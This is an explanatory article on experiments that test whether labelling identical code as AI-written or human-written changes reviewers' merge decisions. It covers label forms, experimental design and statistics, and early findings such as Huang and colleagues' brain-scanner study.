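# Does labelling code as AI-generated change whether reviewers merge it? The experiments and their findings

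## What is being tested when the same code is labelled as human-written or AI-written?

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program before it is merged into the shared code. Reviewers look for faults and judge whether the change makes sense and whether the project can maintain it. Much of what they review now comes partly or wholly from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind tools such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and some projects require contributors to disclose this. Source-attribution experiments test how this disclosure affects the review. Researchers show reviewers identical code with different statements about who or what wrote it, so that any difference in the response comes from the statement.

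### Reviews, pull requests and merging

On GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, developers usually submit a change as a pull request so that others can review it before it is added to the code base. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with a short message describing it. The reviewer sees the added and deleted lines, the description, the author's name and often the results of automated tests.

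The merge decision is the reviewer's choice to accept a change into the code base or to hold it back by rejecting it, requesting changes or sending it for testing. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three options for a reviewer. "Comment" leaves feedback without taking a position, "Approve" signals that the changes are ready to merge, and "Request changes" flags problems that the author should fix first. Closing the pull request without merging it rejects the change outright. Approving a change does not merge it, although a project's administrators can require approval before merging.

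Reviewers rarely have enough time or information to establish that a change is correct. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers therefore also rely on what they know about the author's past contributions, familiarity with that part of the code, and responsiveness to questions. Information about authorship thus mattered in review long before LLMs. An AI label adds to this information, but it also makes some of the rest harder to use, because an author's good track record means less if they did not write the code.

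### The forms a label takes

An attribution label is any statement shown with the code about who or what wrote it. A common form is the co-author trailer, a line in the commit message that begins "Co-authored-by:". *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes it as a GitHub feature for crediting several authors with one commit. Coding agents, LLM-based programs that carry out whole tasks in a code base, often use it to credit themselves. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in October 2025 for one e-mail address that Claude Code puts in its commits and found about 2.7 million matches. Other agents appear as the commit's only author, add a "Generated by" line, or put their name in the name of the branch that holds the change. A pull request can also carry a tag such as "ai-generated",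 but such tags were much rarer, with about 1,900 matches.

Some projects prescribe how contributors disclose AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) describes one project, picoclaw, that makes contributors choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". Another, Terraform, asks anyone submitting through an LLM agent to disclose it in the pull request title. Contributors to the Linux kernel add an "Assisted-by" line. Under the earlier rules, that line named the agent and the model version; a July 2026 patch on the kernel mailing list, *coding-assistants* (2026), reduced the entry to "LLM".

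Experimenters have imitated several of these forms. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) ended each commit message with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) instead placed a comment header above a highlighted block of code. The header named an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave a generation date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The comparison condition had no label.

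Butler and colleagues compared a statement that AI was used with a statement that it was not, whereas Khojah and colleagues compared a statement that AI was used with no statement, which left reviewers to make their own assumptions about the unlabelled code. The comment header also contained a prompt, which gave reviewers information about what the code should do. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. Any effect of the header may therefore come partly from the prompt rather than from the AI label.

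Outside the laboratory, labels do not reliably show who wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) therefore treats them as declarations, and notes that co-author trailers can vanish when a developer combines several commits into one before merging. Developers can also switch the trailers off. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with some trace of a coding agent had none in their commits. *AgenTag* (2026) found that in AIDev, a research collection of pull requests, at least 5% of those classed as human contained a disclosure of help from an agent.

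Human-written code can also be labelled as AI-written. In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that credits Copilot as a co-author of commits, but left it off by default. According to Sourav Rudra of the news site It's FOSS, Microsoft turned it on by default in April, and the editor began adding the credit even to commits written without Copilot. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that Microsoft reversed the change after developers complained.

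### AI as author, AI as tool

A reviewer could reasonably respond differently to "AI wrote this" and "a person wrote this with AI help". Rahman and colleagues distinguish the two by who controls the work. They define AI assistance as a person using AI while remaining the main decision-maker, and AI authorship as reviewers perceiving that an AI system produced a substantial part of the change. Much real work falls between the two, as when a developer generates a draft with AI and then rewrites half of it.

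A label can change both who a reviewer thinks produced the code and who they think answers for it. The Linux kernel's rules separate the two. According to its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for it. A reviewer may hold back an autonomous agent's pull request because there is no named colleague responsible for the code whom they can question, even if they think the code is probably fine.

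"AI-assisted" may not always be a milder label than "AI-generated". Schilke and Reimann, whose work on trust Butler and colleagues discuss, argued that people may trust a human who discloses AI use less than an AI agent working alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who was in charge. The engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment did not mark down authors who disclosed AI use, but the experiment had no autonomous-agent condition. Without further evidence, a result for one of these labels can't be assumed to hold for the other.

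### The question, stated exactly

With the code held fixed, does changing the label change the merge decision? For a particular change $c$, the label effect on merging is

$$\Pr(\text{merge} \mid c, \text{"AI"}) - \Pr(\text{merge} \mid c, \text{"human"}).$$

The experiments estimate how much a reviewer's chance of merging the same code changes when it is labelled as AI-written instead of human-written. A negative difference means that the AI label makes merging less likely. A reviewer can see the same code for the first time only once, so experimenters assign the labels at random to estimate the difference. Raw merge rates from real projects cannot provide this estimate, because AI and human pull requests also differ in their code and workflow.

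A label can change how well reviewers tell correct code from faulty code without changing the overall merge rate. In an invented example, half the changes contain a bug. Reviewers merge 70% of the correct changes and 40% of the faulty ones under a human label, and 80% and 30% under an AI label. The overall merge rate is 55% in both cases, even though reviewers judge the code better under the AI label. Experimenters can detect this only if they know which changes are faulty, so some plant the bugs themselves.

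Whether AI code is better or worse than human code is a separate question. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with the output of three LLMs of the time. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems. If reviewers merged less of that AI code, they might be reacting to the vulnerabilities. Holding the code fixed removes this explanation. Any remaining label effect is not necessarily irrational, because a reviewer who knows that AI code in a project tends to have security holes has a reason to check labelled code harder, even when the code under review is sound.

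Whether reviewers can recognise AI code unaided is a separate question. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants code written by Copilot and told only half of them where it came from. The others often failed to realise that an LLM had written it. Software does better. The classifier in *AgenTag* detects undisclosed AI authorship with a balanced F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, but it relies on the text of the pull request, and the code itself adds almost nothing. So a label can give reviewers information they would probably not have got from reading the code.

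### Why the answer could go either way

The most obvious prediction is that reviewers will distrust code labelled as AI-written. If they expect AI code to be bad, or dislike its use, they would merge less of it whether or not it is correct. Butler and colleagues summarise three earlier studies that point towards distrust. In one, by Huang and colleagues, programmers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than patches labelled as human-made.

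Over-reliance would have the opposite effect. Rahman and colleagues warn that reviewers may approve plausible-looking AI code without adequate scrutiny, a familiar risk with automated systems. A reviewer who thinks the tool is competent may let through faults they would have questioned in a colleague's work.

The label might also change how people read code without making them more or less favourable to it overall. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, participants who knew that the code came from Copilot searched more and did better at validating and repairing it, but had a higher mental workload. If review works the same way, an AI label should reduce the number of bugs merged without changing how often correct code is merged.

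The label may also make no difference. Reviewers may ignore it and judge the change by its code and tests, and where everyone uses AI, the label may be too ordinary to provoke a reaction. Of the 447 Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment, 97.8% used AI to generate code.

| Prediction | Correct code under an AI label | Faulty code under an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | merged less often | merged less often |
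| Over-reliance | merged more often | merged more often |
| Closer reading | merged about as often, or more | merged less often |
| No difference | merged as often | merged as often |

Distrust and closer reading both make reviewers more likely to reject faulty code, so an experiment that uses only buggy changes cannot distinguish between them. A null result is also ambiguous, because some reviewers' distrust of AI-written code can cancel out others' over-reliance on it.

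### What the studies measure

Only some of the research records a decision to accept or reject code. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants accept or reject a proposed revision labelled as human or AI. They controlled whether the revision was correct, so they could count over-compliance (accepting an incorrect change) separately from under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). Each revision was a small edit made in answer to a reviewer's comment rather than a whole pull request, but accepting or rejecting it resembles a merge decision. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, by Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), participants picked the better of two patches, learned that one came from a human and the other from an LLM, and could then switch. They could not reject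 both, so the study measured which patch they preferred, not whether they would merge either.

Other experimenters collect ratings. Butler and colleagues asked their engineers to rate the code's quality, readability and security, and its author's competence, but never asked whether they would merge it. A lower rating need not turn an approval into a refusal, because the code may still be above the reviewer's cut-off for merging. For example, engineers in the same experiment rated identical code lower when it was labelled as the work of someone with a junior title, but that label changed neither their hiring recommendations nor the number of comments they left.

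Reading behaviour is a third kind of outcome. Khojah and colleagues used an eye tracker to record how long reviewers' eyes rested on a block of code and how far they jumped between stops. Such data can show that a label changes attention, but not whether the extra attention helped reviewers find faults. The researchers put faults into the code but did not score whether participants found them.

The last kind is stated willingness, or what people say they would do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked practitioners how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automated tests. For refactors, which reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents gave the AI version a lower score than the human version and 21 gave it a higher one. But the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation, so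 the gap is an upper bound on the effect of authorship alone. People also report their own reviewing inaccurately. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

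## How do experiments separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code?

Experimenters keep the code the same and randomly assign the label each reviewer sees. In a hypothetical experiment, eighty developers each review eight short pull requests and merge or reject each one. Half of the pull requests are labelled "Written by an AI coding agent" and the other half "Written by a developer on the team". The researcher wants to know whether the AI label makes developers merge the same code less often.

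Merge records from real projects can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose reviewers ignore labels and merge 90% of routine changes and 60% of difficult ones. If 80% of the AI-labelled changes are routine but only 40% of the human-labelled ones are, reviewers will merge 84% of the AI-labelled changes and 72% of the human-labelled ones. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the kind of work people give to AI. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, calls this selection bias, meaning a difference between two groups that would have existed without any treatment. Assigning the labels at random removes this bias, because the kind of change no longer influences which label it gets.

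### Choosing the code and assigning the labels

The researcher first chooses eight snippets that either a person or an AI could plausibly have written. If a snippet contains a giveaway, such as a comment signed by its author, reviewers will disbelieve one of the labels. Khojah and colleagues took their code from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so they knew people had written all of it. Three PhD students then helped them find passages that could pass for LLM output. The team also removed code that depended on other files, since reviewers might have concentrated on it for reasons unrelated to the label.

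Next, the researcher makes two versions of each snippet that are identical except that one has a seeded bug. Automated tests confirm that the correct version works and the buggy one fails, so every decision to merge or reject has a right answer. The buggy version isn't longer or harder to read than the correct one, so length and readability can't explain why reviewers reject it more often.

Two labels and two versions make four conditions. No developer can usefully see the same snippet in more than one of them, because they would recognise the code and perhaps remember the bug. The researcher therefore splits the 80 developers at random into four groups of 20 and rotates the conditions across the groups:

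| Group | Snippets 1–2 | Snippets 3–4 | Snippets 5–6 | Snippets 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | human label, correct | human label, buggy | AI label, correct | AI label, buggy |
| 2 | human label, buggy | AI label, correct | AI label, buggy | human label, correct |
| 3 | AI label, correct | AI label, buggy | human label, correct | human label, buggy |
| 4 | AI label, buggy | human label, correct | human label, buggy | AI label, correct |

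Each developer sees two snippets in each condition, and each snippet appears in every condition, with a different group of developers seeing it each time. A snippet that is hard to understand therefore counts equally towards the merge rates for both labels. If snippets 1 to 4 had always carried the AI label, nobody could tell whether developers were reacting to the label or to those snippets. Developers are split into groups at random, so a strict developer is as likely to land in one group as in another. Some imbalance will remain by chance, which the statistical analysis has to allow for.

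Each developer also gets the snippets in a separate random order. People get tired over eight reviews and learn what sort of bug to look for, so if the AI-labelled snippets always came last, either change could look like an effect of the label. Spreading labels and positions evenly in this way is called counterbalancing. Khojah and colleagues counterbalanced with eight fixed orders and assigned four participants to each. Butler and colleagues relied more on random assignment. They created four fictional authors, two with a junior title and two with a senior one, and randomly chose one of each pair to be the AI user. They then shuffled the authors and the snippets separately and paired them.

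For every decision, the researcher records the developer, the snippet, its version and label, its position in the order, and the choice. Khojah and colleagues gave participants GitHub's three options, but one of these, commenting, is hard to count as either a merge or a rejection, so the invented experiment allows only "merge" and "reject". The researcher writes down the main comparison before collecting any data, which guards against looking at a dozen outcomes and reporting only the one that showed a difference.

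### Should each reviewer see one label or both?

The invented experiment has a within-subjects design, in which every developer sees both labels. In a between-subjects version, 40 developers would see only the AI label and the other 40 only the human label.

The within-subjects design has more statistical power, meaning it is more likely to detect a label effect of a given size. Some developers merge nearly everything, while others reject most of what they see. When each developer makes four decisions under each label, their general strictness affects both merge rates equally. In the between-subjects version, a few extra lenient developers in one group would raise that group's merge rate. Simulations in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) suggest that a between-subjects design needs four to eight times as many participants for the same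 power. They drew on field experiments about gift exchange, so the ratio for code review could be quite different.

The extra power depends on three further assumptions that List sets out: participants stay for the whole experiment, their response to a treatment doesn't depend on when they receive it, and earlier treatments don't affect how they respond to later ones. The last is usually the hardest to defend. A developer who finds a serious bug in the first AI-labelled snippet might distrust the other AI-labelled snippets, or might start checking everything more carefully, including the human-labelled code. In the second case, the two merge rates move closer together and the experiment underestimates the label effect. A random order spreads this carryover across the snippets but doesn't remove it.

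Medical researchers often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. Reviewers can't unlearn what they have seen, so software researchers have to rely more on a statistical model with terms for position, order and carryover (the effect of the previous treatment). Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 67 experiments in which participants received the treatments in different orders. Only about 3% modelled carryover, and the median experiment had 21 participants. Khojah and colleagues did model carryover.

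Participants who see both labels may also guess what the researcher is testing. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson write that demand effects arise when people distort their behaviour to confirm what they think the hypothesis is. A developer who thinks the experiment is about distrust of AI might reject more AI-labelled code to be helpful. Another might deliberately treat both labels alike. List notes that people in within-subjects experiments often behave more rationally and follow social norms more closely, because they have something to compare with. If the norm among developers is to judge the code and ignore its author, a within-subjects experiment could miss a bias that affects their ordinary reviews.

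Experimenters usually limit demand effects by making the study's purpose hard to guess. Khojah and colleagues invited people to a code review study without mentioning LLMs. Butler and colleagues described their study as research on how people approach code reviews. They put the AI disclosure in a commit message, on a page that also gave the author's name, photo and title. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

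In a between-subjects experiment, such as *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, each participant sees only one label and so has less reason to suspect that the experiment is about labels. But the result then shows how reviewers respond when every change they see has the same label, whereas many real reviewers see a mixture. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe cases where between-subjects and within-subjects designs produced the same result and cases where they did not.

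The researcher can get a rough between-subjects comparison from the invented experiment by using only the first snippet each developer reviewed. No developer has seen another label yet, so there is no carryover. However, this leaves about 40 decisions per label, and the margin of error on the difference would be around 22 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a very large discrepancy between the designs.

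### False labels and placebo labels

If developers wrote all eight snippets, every AI label in the invented experiment is false. The researcher needs this deception to put either label on any snippet, and should tell the participants the truth afterwards. Some may suspect it during the experiment, which weakens the label's effect.

Experimenters can avoid lying to participants by using only AI-written code and disclosing its origin to some of them, as Tang and colleagues did. But such an experiment can't show how reviewers respond to human-written code labelled as AI-generated, which they may come across in practice.

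A larger design can separate the real origin from the stated one. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an experiment on literary style, 186 people read passages with no authorship label, 185 saw correct labels and 185 saw the labels swapped. A similar experiment on code would take a human-written and an AI-written solution to each task and show each one under both labels. The researcher could then see whether an AI label has a bigger effect on code that came from an AI, perhaps because its style makes the label more convincing. In the literary experiment, the researchers did not ask the unlabelled group about their use of AI writing tools, because the question might have made them think about AI.

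An unlabelled condition helps show which label is responsible for a difference. Suppose developers merge 55% of the human-labelled snippets and 45% of the AI-labelled ones. If they merge 54% of the unlabelled ones, the AI label is lowering the rate, and if they merge 46%, the human label is raising it. This comparison is imperfect because developers will still assume something about who wrote unlabelled code.

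Adding any line could also change how people review, whatever its content. To test this, researchers can use a placebo label such as "Submitted by Tarn-4", with an invented name that means nothing to the developers. If developers merge 54% of snippets with no label, 48% with the placebo and 45% with the AI label, then six points of the nine-point drop under the AI label could come from attaching an unfamiliar name. Several placebo names are better than one because merge rates will differ a little between them, by chance or because of how the names sound. A difference between two real tools is hard to interpret if it is no larger than the differences between placebos.

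Invented names are also useful when the label does mention AI. Khojah and colleagues chose the fictional CodeForgeAI because participants might have had good or bad experiences with a real tool. Someone who sees "Copilot" could be reacting to that tool rather than to AI in general. But reviewers may distrust an invented tool because it has no track record. An experiment that used both real and invented tools could estimate how much of the label's effect depends on the tool's reputation.

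The labels should differ only in who they say wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues highlighted the labelled code and put a header above it, so some of the extra attention it received could have come from the highlighting. A header of the same colour and length that names a human author would test this. The label's position could also matter, since a label above the code affects the whole review, while reviewers may form an opinion before they see one below it. Researchers can randomise the position and check whether the label's effect changes.

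Wording is harder to match. Butler and colleagues' comparison sentence stated that no AI had been used, which commit messages rarely include and which may itself make a reader think about AI. The invented experiment has a different problem, because only the human label points to a colleague who will answer for the code. Respondents to a survey by Rahman and colleagues were more likely to stop reviewing over unclear ownership when the author was an AI. To isolate authorship, the researcher could name the same responsible developer in both conditions and change only the statement about who wrote the code.

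### Checking whether reviewers noticed and believed the label

A label can't influence a reviewer who doesn't notice it. If the AI label lowers the merge rate by ten percentage points among developers who notice it, but only 60% of developers notice it, the average effect is six points. Researchers therefore use manipulation checks, which ask participants whether they noticed the label and believed it. In the invented experiment, these questions come after the eighth and final decision, because asking about the author after the first snippet would draw attention to the labels on the other seven.

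Butler and colleagues had no such check for the AI disclosure, but they searched participants' optional written feedback for mentions of AI. They found them in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 about the rest. At least some engineers had therefore noticed the label, but the researchers couldn't tell how many from this. They did ask about the author's job level, and only 48.1% of the answers matched the label. The answers correlated with the engineers' ratings of the code at 0.41, while the level actually shown correlated with them at only 0.09. The researchers think that people gave their own judgement of the author. One developer in a pilot had assumed the question was asking for this because it seemed too easy otherwise. A clearer check would ask separately what the label stated and who the participant thinks wrote the code.

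*Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), an MIT experiment, gave 148 people a creative coding tutorial with feedback on their code at four points. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. Two groups saw it labelled as AI feedback, one after 5 seconds and the other after 60. A third group also waited 60 seconds but was told that a human teaching assistant had written it.

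Human feedback normally takes longer, so Morris and Maes needed the second group to separate the effect of the human label from the effect of waiting. People who waited for AI feedback wrote more complex programs than people who got it almost immediately.

Of the 50 people given the human label, 23 did not believe it. Their programs were shorter and 0.77 standard deviations less complex than those of people who had waited the same time for feedback openly labelled as AI. The other 27 spent longer on the task than the same AI group (948 seconds per module compared with 741), but this difference missed the stricter significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set for testing several outcomes. The experiment measured how learners worked after getting feedback, so it can't show how disbelief affects merge decisions, but it does show that researchers can't assume a disbelieved human label works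 like an AI label. If many developers in the invented experiment saw through the human label and resented it, they might merge less of the human-labelled code, which would make the AI label look better by comparison.

Disbelief in the label may have caused the poor results, but the data can't establish this because Morris and Maes randomly assigned the labels, not whether people believed them. The people who disbelieved the label resembled those who accepted it in coding experience, age and attitudes to AI, but they may have been more suspicious or less patient in ways that nobody measured. Participants were also asked about belief only at the end, when someone who had already lost interest in the tutorial might have been more inclined to conclude that the feedback was automated.

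Removing everyone who fails a manipulation check can seriously bias the results, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) showed in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. The people who fail under one label may differ from those who fail under the other, and removing them undoes the random assignment. Aronow, Baron and Pinson found the practice in 59 articles and 36 dissertations. Morris and Maes also removed the 23 disbelievers from their main analysis, which left 125 people.

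This can happen even when equal numbers fail the check in each group. Suppose the label has no effect in a between-subjects version of the invented experiment. In both groups, 20% of developers skim the code and merge 90% of it, 20% are suspicious and merge 20%, and the other 60% merge half, so each group merges 52% overall. Now suppose the skimmers overlook the AI label and the suspicious developers disbelieve the human label. If the researcher drops everyone who failed the check, the merge rate becomes 42.5% under the AI label and 60% under the human label. The exclusions create a 17.5-point difference, even though 20% of developers failed the check in both groups.

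The misreading that makes a participant fail a check can also be part of how the treatment works. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment about nuclear strikes, in which some participants read an article saying that conventional weapons would be moderately less effective. Some took this as a large difference and so failed the check, but their reading of the article still shaped their views. The original study's conclusions came out stronger when the researchers kept these people in the analysis. A reviewer who reads "AI-assisted" and later remembers "AI-written" likewise fails a recall question, but the misreading may be why they rejected the code.

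The safest main analysis keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups. It estimates the effect of showing the label, including to people who ignore or disbelieve it. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, offer a way to use three imperfect checks to estimate the effect among people who absorbed the label. In an earlier experiment on spotting false news, about 82% of participants passed each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had absorbed the material, because some people who understood it still got a question wrong. Their method requires errors on the three checks to be independent, given a participant's background characteristics and whether they absorbed the material. It would be unsuitable for three versions of the same memory question,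 since someone with a poor memory would probably fail all of them.

### Why correct and buggy code need separate scores

Suppose the researcher now compares no label with two wordings of an AI label, X and Y. Without a label, developers merge 80% of the correct snippets and 40% of the buggy ones. With X they merge 70% and 28%, and with Y they merge 80% and 28%. In an experiment that used only buggy code, X and Y would seem to work equally well, since both reduce over-compliance from 40% to 28%. But X also increases under-compliance, the rejection of correct code, from 20% to 30%, while Y leaves it unchanged.

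Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible reasons for this. It assumes that each snippet gives the reviewer an impression of how sound the code is. Correct code makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer merges anything above some threshold. Reviewers can reject more bugs by raising the threshold, which also costs them some correct code. They can also do it by getting better at telling the two kinds apart, which is discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is

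$$d' = z(\text{share of correct code merged}) - z(\text{share of buggy code merged}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.4)$ is −0.25. Without a label, $d'$ is therefore 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09. A reviewer who merged correct and buggy code equally often would score 0. The threshold has a measure of its own,

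$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{share of correct code merged}) + z(\text{share of buggy code merged})\right],$$

and a higher value means a stricter reviewer.

| Label | Correct code merged | Buggy code merged | Discrimination, d' | Threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| X | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Y | 80% | 28% | 1.42 | −0.13 |

Label X made developers stricter with all the code but barely changed their ability to tell correct code from buggy code, which fits the earlier prediction for distrust. Label Y made them noticeably better at telling the two apart, with a smaller increase in strictness, which fits the prediction for closer reading.

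The difference matters more in a real project, where most changes are correct. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a bug. At the rates above, either label would stop six more bugs than no label. But with X, reviewers would also reject 95 more correct changes, while with Y they would reject no more than without a label. Real reviewers would probably not match these rates exactly, because people who see a bug in every second snippet are likely to become stricter than they are at work. Experiments with many seeded bugs are therefore better for comparing labels than for estimating merge rates in real projects.

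The calculation of $d'$ also assumes that impressions of correct and buggy code follow normal curves with the same spread. Merge decisions alone can't test this in a simple experiment. To test it, the researcher could also ask developers how confident they were in each decision, which would give several thresholds to compare instead of one.

### How many decisions are enough?

Before starting, the researcher should work out how many decisions the experiment needs. For two merge rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of independent decisions per label is

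$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the top of the fraction is about 7.85 × 0.49 and the bottom is 0.01, so the researcher needs 385 decisions per label. A slightly different version of the formula gives 388. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, so a fall from 50% to 45% requires more than 1,560 per label.

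The invented experiment has 640 decisions, or 320 per label, which is slightly too few. If the decisions were independent, it would have about a 72% chance of detecting a ten-point fall and only about a 25% chance of detecting a five-point fall. But decisions by the same developer tend to be similar, so in a between-subjects design each one provides less information. If every developer reviewed eight snippets and the correlation between their decisions were 0.1, the researcher would need 1.7 times as many decisions than if the decisions were independent, or about 82 developers per label. In a within-subjects design the similarity can help, because comparing the labels cancels out each developer's general strictness.

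Differences in discrimination are even harder to detect because each estimate combines two merge rates, each from half the data. Label Y raised $d'$ by 0.33. If every row of the table above came from 160 decisions on correct code and 160 on buggy code, the 95% confidence interval for that increase would run from about −0.09 to 0.75, so even this sizeable improvement could be due to chance.

### Reading a result that finds no difference

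Suppose the developers merge 160 of the 320 human-labelled snippets (50%) and 147 of the 320 AI-labelled ones (46%). The difference is not statistically significant. A gap of this size would be unsurprising whether the label had no effect or a modest one, so the result does not show that the label makes no difference.

A confidence interval shows which effects remain plausible. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% interval here runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 4, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the ten-point fall the researcher was looking for. With 3,200 decisions per label and merge rates of 50% and 49.5%, the result would still be non-significant, but the interval would run only from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2. If the researcher had decided beforehand that effects under five points were too small to matter, this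 result would be good evidence that the label makes no important difference.

Butler and colleagues used a confidence interval to rule out a penalty as large as the one in an earlier study. However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for engineers who overlooked the disclosure. If many did, the effect on those who read it could lie outside the interval.

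## Do people accept or reject the same code differently when it is labelled as machine-written?

Several experiments have measured what programmers think of code labelled as machine-written, but only a few have recorded whether they accept it. The earliest came before LLM coding tools and labelled code as the work of an automated program repair tool, which typically takes a program that fails a test and tries edits until the tests pass. The resulting patch can still be wrong, because tests check only part of what a program should do. By 2020 companies such as Facebook had begun to use these tools, but few programmers had much experience reviewing their patches.

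### Early studies of trust in automated repair

*Trust in Automated Software Repair* (Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues, 2019) compared how inexperienced and experienced programmers judged repairs attributed to a person or to a repair program. The inexperienced programmers found the automated repairs more trustworthy than the human ones. After reviewing the repairs, the two groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to trust the program.

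A year later, *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite preference among more experienced programmers. Its 51 participants knew C and had worked for at least three years. They rated repairs attributed to a human as more trustworthy and were more willing to reuse them. Whether the code had comments in its header made no significant difference.

Both teams measured ratings and stated intentions, not decisions to accept or reject code.

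### Huang and colleagues' brain-scanner experiment

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) asked 37 computer science students at the University of Michigan, 26 of them undergraduates, to accept or reject 60 real pull requests from open-source C and C++ projects. Each student reviewed the code in a brain scanner with a built-in eye tracker and pressed a button to record each decision. The pull requests had to fit on the scanner's monitor, so they were short, averaging 2.7 changed lines.

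Before each pull request, students saw a screen for five seconds that introduced its supposed author with a photo of a man, a photo of a woman, or a picture of a computer, which stood for an automated repair tool. The pull request then appeared for 25 seconds with the same picture beside it. People had actually written all 60 pull requests. The researchers made two versions of the materials, each with 20 pull requests per label, and gave every pull request a different label in the second version. Each student saw only one version, so they never saw the same code twice. The researchers told students only that the study was about how programmers decide whether to accept a change, and explained its real purpose afterwards.

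| Author label | Pull requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Machine | 78.03% |
| Man | 79.68% |
| Woman | 84.36% |

These rates come from 1,722 decisions by 36 students, since one student left the scanner early. If the label made no difference, rates at least this far apart would occur less than 5% of the time (chi-square test, p < 0.05). The association between label and decision was weak, with a Cramér's V below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

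Huang and colleagues concluded that people were 4% less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-written. That figure matches the gap, in percentage points, between the acceptance rate for the machine label and the average rate for the man and woman labels. Most of the gap comes from the high acceptance rate for pull requests labelled as written by women. The rate for the machine label was only 1.65 points lower than the rate for the man label.

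The chi-square test compares all three labels at once, so its p-value does not show that the machine label differs from each human label. Rough 95% intervals for each comparison can be calculated by assuming that the decisions were independent and evenly split between the labels. For the machine label's acceptance rate relative to the man label's, the interval runs from about 6 points lower to 3 points higher. Relative to both human labels together, it runs from about 8 points lower to no difference, which is borderline. Only the difference from the woman label is clear, at about 2 to 11 points lower. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a machine penalty than the chi-square result suggests, and much of what it found concerns gender.

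Those intervals are also somewhat too narrow. Each pull request appeared under only two of the three labels, so each label covers 40 of the 60 pull requests, and any two labels share only 20. An easy pull request that never carried the machine label would raise both human rates and leave the machine rate unchanged. Because the pairing was random, these differences are equally likely to favour any label, but they add uncertainty that the chi-square test doesn't account for.

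The analysis is also missing about 20% of the decisions. Thirty-six students reviewing 60 pull requests each would have made 2,160 decisions, but the analysis contains only 1,722. Students probably ran out of time on many of the others, because the average decision took more than 20 of the 25 seconds allowed. If they ran out of time more often under one label, the remaining decisions would not be a fair comparison.

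Some decisions are missing, but the larger problem is that the researchers planted no bugs and did not score the pull requests as correct or faulty. Students who rejected more machine-labelled code may therefore have turned down good changes, caught bad ones, or both.

The label made little difference to how long students spent on a pull request. On average, they spent 21.7 seconds on one labelled as written by a machine, the same on one labelled as written by a man, and 20.8 seconds on one labelled as written by a woman. Usable eye-tracking data from 24 students showed no significant effect of the label on overall measures such as how often their eyes stopped.

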